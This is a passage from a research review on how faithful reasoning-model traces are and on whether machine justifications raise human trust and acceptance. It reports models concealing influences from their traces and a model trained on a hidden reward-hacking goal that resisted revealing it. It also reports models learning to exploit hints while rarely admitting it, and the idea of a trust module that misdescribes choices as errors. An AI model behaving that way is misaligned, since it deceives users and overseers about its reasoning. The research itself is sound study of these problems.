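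R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, so three groups of researchers have measured the same model's faithfulness at 39, 59 and 75 per cent. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result to more obvious hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition alone can change a result substantially. For the professor hint, a language model acting as judge classified 53.9 per cent of traces as acknowledging the influence, while a procedure that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said" classified 97.3 per cent that way. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but far fewer made clear that the professor's opinion had decided the answer.

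A reasoning trace may only mention a cue ("a professor thinks it's C") or may include it as the reason for the answer ("I'm going with C because a professor thinks so"). In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) counted only the second kind of statement. Their test questions, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, had no single right answer. The model also received a clue about the user's outlook, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers recorded whether the answer followed that outlook and whether the trace contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it.

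They combine the two in one measure. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the user's outlook, and $V$ is the share of those whose traces state the decision, then the share of all answers that follow it without saying so is

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

For example, if half of all answers follow the user's outlook, and the decision to do so appears in the traces for 40 per cent of those answers, then 30 per cent of all answers were tailored without a stated decision.

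The researchers put the clue either in the user's own message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. The clue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browser history, from which the model had to infer them. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the user's views. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

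A second language model, acting as judge, counted more stated decisions for every model, so the exact levels are uncertain, but its counts confirmed the main pattern. The software at Southside hospital puts patients from desk 3 first. A language model doing that job would probably get the desk number from a registration record that it looked up, and would have to infer what the number meant. If the findings about users' opinions carry over to triage, a trace is likely to leave out this kind of influence.

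Patients would be even less likely to hear about it, because they usually see the final answer and not the trace. Young searched both for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, which may be too strong. People who ask a multiple-choice question don't usually want to hear about the grader, and a model may simply have learned to be brief, but the user still gets an incomplete explanation.

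Hint tests check only for the one influence that the researchers planted. A trace may mention the professor but omit something else, or omit the professor but report the rest of the reasoning accurately. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have argued that traces can be very useful for spotting misbehaviour even if they are not fully faithful. The hint results don't contradict this, because a monitor that catches 70 per cent of bad influences is well worth having. But a patient who wants to know why she is waiting has only one explanation, and she can't tell whether it is faithful.

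### How people read a trace

Even a trace that contains everything important can mislead someone who misunderstands how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for primary-school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model write the next part again. If the new sentence meant something different, the original must have depended on the removed sentence.

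Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the later sentence. The average score was 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody got half of the questions right. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those who used AI more often. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

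In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to plan its solution instead of stating the distance. A reader would naturally look for an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, and one of the other three choices gave it.

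This example also suggests a reason not to make too much of the result. The original problem gave the length of the sprints, so the model could still find it after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. Their test detects what made the model write a particular sentence next, which may differ from what the solution logically needs. Readers who thought the distance mattered were right about the maths but misjudged what would happen if the sentence disappeared, even though Levy and colleagues had told them that this was the question and shown them how the new sentence would begin.

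Readers scored 37.8 per cent on R1's traces but 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Some models may therefore write traces that are easier to interpret, although 37.8 per cent is still a low score.

The reasoning traces that are most useful for training models may also be the least pleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models to answer questions about overlapping events, such as who held one job while someone else held another. They trained on four kinds of text: R1's original traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards by another model, and short, correct derivations produced by a program. R1's original traces gave the most accurate results in three of the four models, while the program's derivations were among the least helpful.

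Human readers had nearly the opposite preference. A separate group of 25 people rated each type of text. Readers gave R1's traces 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's derivations. They also found R1's traces far more tiring and frustrating. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should stop expecting one text to serve both purposes and write explanations for users separately.

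That is reasonable for readability, but the study can't be used to determine which text was most faithful. A trace can be good training material without describing how R1 reached its answer. Readers rated "faithfulness" by whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the facts in the passage, which is closer to plausibility on Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. The explanations written afterwards scored well on this measure (4.26 and 4.29), although a different model wrote them from only R1's trace and answer.

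### Can models learn to describe themselves?

All these failures occurred in models not specifically trained to report on their own workings. Some researchers have tried training models to do this, with better results.

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues gave language models a test much like the one Morris used on people choosing homes. They trained GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays, using random weights for their attributes. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work them out from what people generally want in a flat. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights, yet the model could report its weights with some accuracy. Further training on correct reports made it more accurate, including about decisions outside that training. This suggests that a model can report more than a culturally plausible story,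 at least when it weighs a few named attributes against each other.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how changes to their internal activity affect the output, and which words in the input influenced an answer. They used existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent.

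Li and colleagues also compared training a model to explain itself with training a different model to explain it. Self-explanation generally worked better, even when the other model was significantly more capable. As in comparisons of people with observers, a model seems to have some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. The approach depends on the interpretability methods that supply the answers used in training. If those methods miss part of a computation, the model will learn to miss it too. Accurately describing a feature also falls far short of explaining why one patient went ahead of another.

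Other experiments test whether a model has self-knowledge without special training. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude while it was running, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time. But it almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing, so the correct reports were probably not lucky guesses.

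Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles Johansson's trick with the photographs. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into one of Claude's replies and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for writing it. Claude seems to have checked some internal record of what it had been about to write, which most of Johansson's participants did not do.

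These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a user couldn't tell from a higher average whether a particular self-explanation was accurate, and training for other goals can work against training for accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that when they rewarded models for answers that exploited a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Training that rewards users' approval could have a similar effect if users prefer the schoolbook explanation.

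### Faithful explanations in ordinary words

Claude's explanation of its sum was wrong because it described carrying the 1, a human method that the model hadn't used. Claude could have said, "I estimated the total, worked out the last digit separately and put the two together." Most people would understand that as easily as the explanation Claude gave, so human language was no obstacle to a faithful explanation here.

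AI systems often use methods close enough to a person's that an explanation can be both faithful and natural. When Claude connected Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, it took the steps a person would take, and an explanation that listed them would be both. The same is true of an agent that chooses its actions from a list of goals, or of triage software that estimates each patient's risk of dying. A system that relied on a planted hint could also give a reason that a person might give, such as "I chose C because the professor did."

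Claims about goals are harder to check. Most of these experiments test whether a model can report what influenced it, but a sentence such as "I wanted a doctor to reach him" also makes a claim about what the model was trying to achieve. The closest evidence comes from a version of Claude that Anthropic trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when researchers asked, but they found features for it inside the model. Although this was an artificial case, it shows that asking a model about its goals is a poor way to check them.

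Some decisions also have no short, faithful explanation in any style. If a model combines hundreds of weak signals, a sentence that mentions two of them will be easy to understand but will leave out most of the basis for the decision. The honest options are to say that the decision had no single reason or to use a simpler model.

A hospital can test what influences the software without relying on its explanations. Southside could take last month's patients, change every registration to desk 1 and run the software again. If the order of the queue changes, the desk matters, and any explanations for the original queue that mention only blood pressure and chest pain left out a cause. This method detects only influences that somebody thinks to test.

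## Whether justifications make people accept a machine's moral decisions

Indurkhya predicted that people would accept more of a machine's moral decisions if it gave them compelling reasons. Psychologists have since tested parts of this prediction, but they have measured different reactions, not all of which amount to acceptance. Suppose the woman in the waiting room asks why the man went in first, and the software answers that whoever stands to lose most by waiting should go first. She might blame the software less for making her wait, trust it more with later decisions, or come to agree that the man should have gone first.

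She can have one of these reactions without the others. She may still think her arm should have come first but conclude that the software has sensible priorities, or she may agree that the man should have come first and still not want software to run the queue.

Indurkhya is most interested in Sophie's choices, where neither option is better. For him, it would be enough if people who would have chosen differently could live with the machine's decision and let it keep making others like it. They would have to blame the machine less and trust it a fair amount. When a machine only advises, acceptance does mean agreement, because the nurse either follows the software's advice or doesn't. Justifications seem to reduce blame and increase trust more than they increase agreement.

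### Robots that justify what they did

Phillips and Malle (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. They start from the fact that a robot must sometimes break one norm to follow another, so somebody will disapprove whichever it chooses. They compared explanations, which give the reasons the robot acted, with justifications, which also name the norms and values that the act upheld.

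In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants directly disagreed with what the robot had done. The norm or value in a justification therefore seems to have had an effect of its own, beyond any benefit of the robot accounting for itself in some way. Phillips and Malle replicated the result, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

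This is the best evidence Indurkhya has, but the justifications did not remove the blame. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act but still credit it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general. People often react to each other this way. A football fan can be furious about a penalty and still be happy for the same referee to run the next match. For hard dilemmas, this is close to what Indurkhya needs, but it does not mean that the justification changed anyone's mind about the act.

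The credit also depends on the assumption that the robot was following the norm it cites, from which people reasonably infer that it will follow the norm again. If the justification is a rationalization, that inference is wrong, but listeners would presumably trust the robot just as much.

Justifying a choice does not always restore trust, though. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness. Explaining the choice repaired people's view of the partner's ability, but not of its benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for humans and robots.

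"I put the mission first" appeals to a value, so it is a kind of justification. It may have had less effect because that value competed with the listeners' own safety, whereas Phillips and Malle's participants judged the robot as observers. If so, a justification might satisfy onlookers but not the people the choice put at risk, though neither study tested this.

The result also gives designers a bad incentive. If people forgive errors more readily than choices, a module meant to restore trust would work best if it described the software's choices as errors. It would then tell a patient that the software had missed her symptoms, when in fact the software had deliberately passed her over.

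*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* found that the way a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour had no significant effect on participants' moral judgements or trust when they watched the robot on video. The robot used five types of explanation that the researchers had already identified: it acted to advance itself, to advance others, or to do what was good, logical or normal. Whether the explanation matched the participant's own way of seeing the behaviour didn't seem to matter either.

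The effects were still limited when the robot was in the same room. People held it less responsible for behaviour involving liberty or oppression if it explained that it was doing what was normal. People whose view differed from the robot's explanation preferred to keep further away from it, but did not trust it significantly less.

These results count against tailoring explanations to the audience, which Indurkhya's module would probably have to do. They are also hard to reconcile with Phillips and Malle's results, since "because it was good" sounds more like a justification than "because it was logical", so it should have worked better. Perhaps a general appeal to goodness is too vague to help, because the listener can't tell from it which norm the robot was following.

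In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023) asked participants to question Delphi, an AI system trained to answer moral questions, and judge whether it was morally competent and trustworthy. Delphi appeared either as a humanlike robot or as a web page. Participants rated both versions highly on moral competence, morality and trustworthiness, but criticized them for being unable to justify their judgements. They also had little intention of relying on Delphi in future.

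The study can't show whether participants would have relied on Delphi if it had given reasons, because neither version could give any. Some people may not want moral guidance from a machine however good its reasons are. The study is more useful as a warning about trust ratings. If people can rate a machine as trustworthy and still not intend to rely on it, then the trustworthiness that Phillips and Malle's robots regained may not be enough to make people accept the robots' next decision.

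### Advice with and without reasons

Researchers can measure agreement with a machine's advice by asking people for their own judgement afterwards. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to block it, which will kill him. The dilemma is whether it is right to push him.

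Before answering, participants read a short exchange in which someone asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The reply recommended the sacrifice or advised against it. In half of the conditions it included an argument. In the other half, the researchers had cut the argument and left the recommendation word for word. They attributed the reply either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", though ChatGPT had written all of it in December 2022. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. These are the shares who thought it right to push the stranger:

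| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, for the sacrifice | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against it | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, for the sacrifice | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against it | 27% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers found no sign that including the argument changed it. In three of the four rows, the advice was slightly more influential without the argument. With about 160 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

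Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument, giving it an average rating of 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one. But the arguments did not increase agreement, so plausibility ratings alone might have misled researchers about whether giving reasons works.

Krügel and colleagues think that moral dilemmas are distressing, so people welcome any advice that resolves one and afterwards look for reasons to justify following it. They cite ratings from people who had followed advice that came with an argument. Those who believed the advice was from ChatGPT gave the advisor less moral authority than those who believed it was from a moral advisor (2.79 versus 3.19), but found the same advice more plausible (4.31 versus 3.79). On this account, people who couldn't justify their choice by the advisor's authority justified it by the quality of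 the argument instead.

The researchers reject the alternative, that people followed ChatGPT because they really did find its advice more plausible, since the advice was identical and people were assigned to groups at random. This isn't convincing, because the label could change how plausible the same words seemed. Someone who expected nonsense from a chatbot in May 2023, when the experiment ran, may have been pleasantly surprised. The researchers' other objection is stronger. Adding an argument to the advice made it more plausible without making people more likely to follow it, so they probably didn't follow it because it was plausible. *Justification optional*, the published version of the study, is more tentative about the explanation.

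*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it did. So designers can't tell whether a justification works by asking people whether it convinced them.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, complain that few people will ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge. They instead use everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism, such as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza or pick up someone else's litter in the park.

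The researchers wanted to know whether people defer to a language model or weigh its reasons. People who defer believe the advice because of its source, while people who weigh the reasons may be persuaded by a good argument even from an adviser they distrust. If people mostly weigh reasons, advice given without them should be much less persuasive.

In the third study by Landes and colleagues, participants received a recommendation from a language model, which gave good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd reasons for it. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people defer one answer at a time, using a rule of thumb the researchers sum up as "this advice seems good enough".

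People therefore seem to read a machine's reasons mainly to check for serious flaws. A module that gave ridiculous reasons would do harm, but one that gave excellent reasons might win no more agreement than a machine that gave none, which is a disappointing result for Indurkhya.

Phillips and Malle's results can still be right, because a justification may serve a different purpose when people judge a robot's decision than when they receive advice. Someone judging a robot after the fact wants to know what sort of agent it is, and can learn about that from the norm it cites. Someone facing the footbridge dilemma already knows that the choice is between five lives and one, so an argument that repeats this adds little. If this is correct, reasons should increase agreement when they include new information, such as a medical fact the patient didn't know, but the advice experiments did not test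 that.

### Agreeing with an adviser one doesn't trust

These experiments give little support to the idea that justifications win agreement by first making people trust the machine, because trust and agreement were only weakly linked. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much. In the second, participants first saw a real model give either sensible advice or inappropriate, tangential advice. Which kind they saw made no difference to how much the model's later advice persuaded them.

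Research on utilitarian advisers also suggests that a machine that reasons this way may persuade people in a particular case without persuading them to accept it as an adviser. Myers and Everett's participants distrusted such advisers most in dilemmas that involved harming someone directly. Even when they agreed with an artificial adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future. Pushing the stranger is a direct harm of this kind, and most people ordinarily think it wrong. Yet at least 70 per cent of Krügel's participants endorsed it after reading advice in its favour.

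Knowing an assistant for longer does not seem to make trust and agreement go together. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and assess threats in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million.

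After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them to minimize total deaths. Thirty of them changed their answers, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. Then the assistant gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of the cadets ended up with their original answers. Nineteen ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at first, and one ended up less protective.

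The robot swayed cadets about as much as the person did, although several wrote that they distrusted it on moral questions. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one explained. Very few cadets wrote that they had followed the advice. They usually gave their own reasons, such as that soldiers, unlike civilians, sign up to fight. This is consistent with Krügel's suggestion that people take the advice and supply the justification themselves, but the advice may instead have reminded them of something they already believed.

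Every cadet in the study received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and none answered again without advice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. The researchers also never tested a recommendation without its goal attached. But the quick reversal is a problem for anyone who wants lasting acceptance. A hospital, for example, would not gain much from patients' agreement if it lasted only until a relative recommended something else.

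### When people like the reasons

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from an expert ethicist. So the ability to compose a persuasive moral case, which must have looked like the hardest part of Indurkhya's module to build in 2019, is now widely available.

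High ratings like these don't show whether people accept what the advice recommends, since readers can admire an argument and still disagree with it. GPT-4o was also advising people on their own dilemmas, not defending a decision it had imposed on someone. It is harder to get people to like such a defense.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* measures whose advice people prefer, which is a little closer to acceptance. People initially preferred the AI's advice in 27 per cent of dilemmas. This rose to 47 per cent once they could see how good the advice was, and it was 53.7 per cent when they didn't know which advice came from the AI.

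Much of the initial reluctance therefore came from low expectations, which good advice can correct. This supports Indurkhya's case, since people seem more open to machines on moral questions than their first reaction suggests. But the quality of the reasons can't explain the remaining gap of about 7 percentage points, because people judged the same advice with and without the label. A module could therefore close that gap only by concealing that it was a machine.

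### Imaginary deaths

In all of these experiments, researchers had to describe a situation and ask people what they thought. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) explain in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that live experiments on life-and-death decisions aren't feasible, and that nobody yet knows what the robots that might make such decisions will be like.

In their own scenario, a train in a coal mine has lost its brakes and will kill the four miners inside unless someone switches it onto a side rail, where it would kill one man who can't hear it coming. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI system decides whether to switch the train. Participants judged whether the decision was wrong and how much blame the decider deserved. They separately rated how much they would trust the decider as a co-worker and how comfortable they would be relying on it in a dangerous task.

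People blamed a human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone. They blamed a robot more for leaving it alone, but only when a drawing showed the robot as mechanical-looking rather than humanoid. If a drawing can change which decision people blame more, a humanlike way of talking might too. A robot that explained itself as a person would might then be blamed more for sacrificing someone, as a person is, which could cancel some of the benefit of its justification. This is speculative, but Phillips and Malle's results make it worth testing.

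In earlier studies of this kind, about 30 per cent of participants dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. A justification from the machine seems unlikely to make them accept its moral decisions.

It is also easier to forgive a robot in an imagined case, because a reader who forgives it for the death of a fictional miner gives up nothing. In Langer's photocopier study, an empty reason seemed to work only when the favour was small. Patients who have waited four hours in pain may examine a justification much more critically. They may instead be more willing to accept one, if they mainly want reassurance that somebody has thought about their case.

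Indurkhya doubts the justifications people give in trolley experiments, which is another reason for caution. If people don't apply their own principles consistently across dilemmas, we shouldn't expect them to apply a machine's consistently either. People may accept a norm as justification for a robot's decision in a coal mine but not for a decision by triage software in an emergency department, so designers would have to test the justification on the people who would hear it.

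## Whether human-style explanations raise trust in everyday tasks

Researchers can stage everyday tasks, which they can't do with runaway-trolley dilemmas. They can ask people to plan a lunch, cook an imaginary egg or approve changes to a work rota, and record what people do with a machine's advice as well as how much they say they trust it.

To support Indurkhya's view, such experiments must show more than that an explanation works better than none. If the woman in the waiting room trusts the software more after hearing "I wanted a doctor to reach him", it may be because any explanation would have satisfied her, or because she learned something useful. To find out what the human style adds, researchers would have to give other people the same information in a machine's terms. Few have done this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

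### Justifications for auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system could give a trace of its steps, a justification of the reasoning behind them, or an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made its advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

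This gives Indurkhya some support, since a trace is the most literal account of what a program did but wasn't the most persuasive explanation. But this kind of justification doesn't have to sound human. For example, the reason missing from MYCIN's tetracycline rule was about children's teeth rather than anyone's goals.

Ye and Johnson expected their result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Triage fits that description fairly well. But 20 auditors is a small sample, and a patient may not want the same things from an explanation as a professional who has to defend the conclusion to a client.

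### Empty explanations from a diet app

Langer's photocopier study led researchers to ask whether people would also accept empty reasons from AI systems. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilograms and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered alternatives.

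Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as the statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned how certain the system was about its recommendation and that the algorithm used her age, weight and height to calculate things like her minimum calorie intake.

Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had seen empty explanations and all ten who had seen real ones. Four people in each of the groups given explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did.

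The empty explanations seem to have worked about as well as the real ones, but the one for the meals wasn't completely empty. People were promised the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason explains nothing, but the promise could still have influenced people, since all four in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. The groups were also so small that a split as uneven as none and four would occur about one time in eleven even if an empty explanation made no difference.

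Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations both with empty ones and with no explanation at all, much as drug trials use a placebo. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested explanations closer to rationalizations. People had to decide whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and some saw an AI's predictions with "bogus explanations", which were plausible but not faithful. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation. Perhaps a specific reason gives people something to disagree with. For example, someone who reads that a song will win because of its chorus may doubt the prediction if they dislike the chorus.

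A real explanation can also lower trust in a system if it makes no sense to people. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people a program that classified images and explained each answer. When the explanations were not meaningful to them, people underestimated the program's accuracy, even though they could see how often it was right. A program that identifies a cat by its whiskers will probably look more competent than one that relies on a patch of carpet, even if both are right equally often.

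That is a good argument for building machines whose reasons people recognize. It is also a temptation to attach recognizable reasons to a machine that doesn't use them, and people who do this might feel they are only correcting an unfair impression.

### Which explanation people trust depends on what they are doing

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of AI explanation. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. It explained its judgment either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. A cook might give similar reasons, such as "it looks like that lasagne we had" or "there's a lot of cheese in it".

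In one experiment, 183 people only had to guess what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the food themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. These were the average trust ratings out of 5:

| Task | Examples | Ingredients | Advice without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the AI's decision | 3.55 | 3.40 | not tested |
| Judge the food | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.17 |

When people judged the food, they trusted advice with either kind of explanation more than advice alone. But they trusted examples more when they were guessing and ingredients more when they were deciding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to explanations when they have their own decision to make. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the deciding task, and eight preferred the examples, as people had in the guessing task.

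So a designer can't find the most trusted explanation by just showing people several and asking. The most trusted one also may not be the most useful. When the AI's advice was wrong, people shown examples, the less trusted explanation, still judged 63 per cent of the plates correctly, compared with 48 per cent for people shown ingredients.

Trust ratings are also easy to manipulate. Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, found that people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

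### The same content in sentences and charts

Some recent experiments keep the content of an explanation fixed and change its form. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. A program suggested settings and, for some tasks, explained which settings to leave alone and how far to adjust the others, using a bar chart, a list of rules, or sentences that GPT-4 had written from the same information.

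Explanations helped people cook an egg in fewer attempts and improved their comprehension and confidence. The three forms of explanation did not differ significantly, so turning the rules into sentences added no detectable benefit. However, the sentences were plain-language instructions to keep some settings stable and fine-tune others, and they didn't give the program's reasons as a person would.

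*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look more favourable to explanations written in sentences. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI showed which facts about a student had influenced its suggestion by highlighting them in a table, drawing a bar chart or describing them in a text.

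When the AI's answer differed from people's first answer, they switched to it 43 per cent of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the chart. Highlighting had no reliable effect. But these estimates are very rough (the true figure for the text could be anywhere from 2 to 22), so the text may not have been more persuasive than the chart. The text and chart groups also took part in a later round than the other two groups, with a different AI model, so some of the apparent effect may come from that change.

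Most participants hadn't read the explanations closely. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them.

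An explanation that people only skim can still persuade them. Spillner and colleagues admit to a similar habit with chatbots, where they notice that a source is given but pay little attention to what it says. People may likewise take a long explanation as a sign that the system has reasons for its answer. Those who had used AI before were less easily persuaded by the explanations.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used explanations that were much more human in style. The researchers had a language model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first person, as if the machine were working out its decision at that moment. The rewritten text had to give three supporting reasons. People trusted the AI more when they saw its reasoning, but made less use of knowledge that only they had.

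The text was a post hoc explanation that drew on a reasoning trace and read like one. The experiment can't show whether the first-person style helped, because the researchers asked for a narrative in both the short and long versions of the reasoning.

### Too many true reasons

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents can explain their actions in human terms without making up reasons. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from a colleague if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen.

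When asked why it picked up its card, the agent can give six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Winikoff's method shortens the answer by leaving out reasons that don't bear on the alternative the questioner has in mind. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent reports only that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

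Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred shorter explanations to full ones, and that the shorter ones led to more trust and a stronger feeling of understanding. But explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations the full explanation did worse than no explanation.

Indurkhya could say that the length of the explanations put people off, rather than the beliefs and desires in them. That is probably right, since nobody asked about a staff card would bring up Ann. But the result shows that a machine can accurately describe its decision in the terms people use for their own and still gain no trust. It doesn't show whether a list of rules would have earned more trust, because Winikoff compared human-style explanations only with each other and with no explanation.

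### A robot that has been eating with friends

Some reasons are convincing only when they come from certain speakers. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 292 Americans to imagine that a stranger offered them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The stranger was either a person or a small humanoid robot, and said they had cookies left over from eating with friends.

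Participants rated how plausible it was that the speaker had just eaten cookies with friends. The average was 5.45 out of 7 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. People who found the story less plausible trusted the speaker less, suspected worse intentions and were less likely to accept the cookie.

The experiment doesn't establish that the robot's absurd excuse reduced people's trust in it. Every robot told the same story, so the researchers measured plausibility without varying it. Someone who is fond of robots might both trust one and judge its story generously. People also rated the story's plausibility after deciding whether to eat the cookie, and those who had said yes may have wanted to think well of the story.

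Lebrun and colleagues report that people were more likely to eat the robot's cookie than the person's, in an analysis that also took plausibility into account. The link between plausibility and acceptance seemed weaker for the robot, but that difference disappeared when the researchers put nine unusual participants back into the data.

A machine that doesn't explain itself can also arouse suspicion. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (2026), Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch had 664 people imagine that a person or one of five robots offered them a free parking spot. Some offers came with an unexplained ten dollars. The money led people to attribute more of a mind to whoever made the offer and to suspect hidden motives. People were more suspicious if they saw whoever made the offer as more lifelike or disturbing, and less suspicious if they saw it as more sociable.

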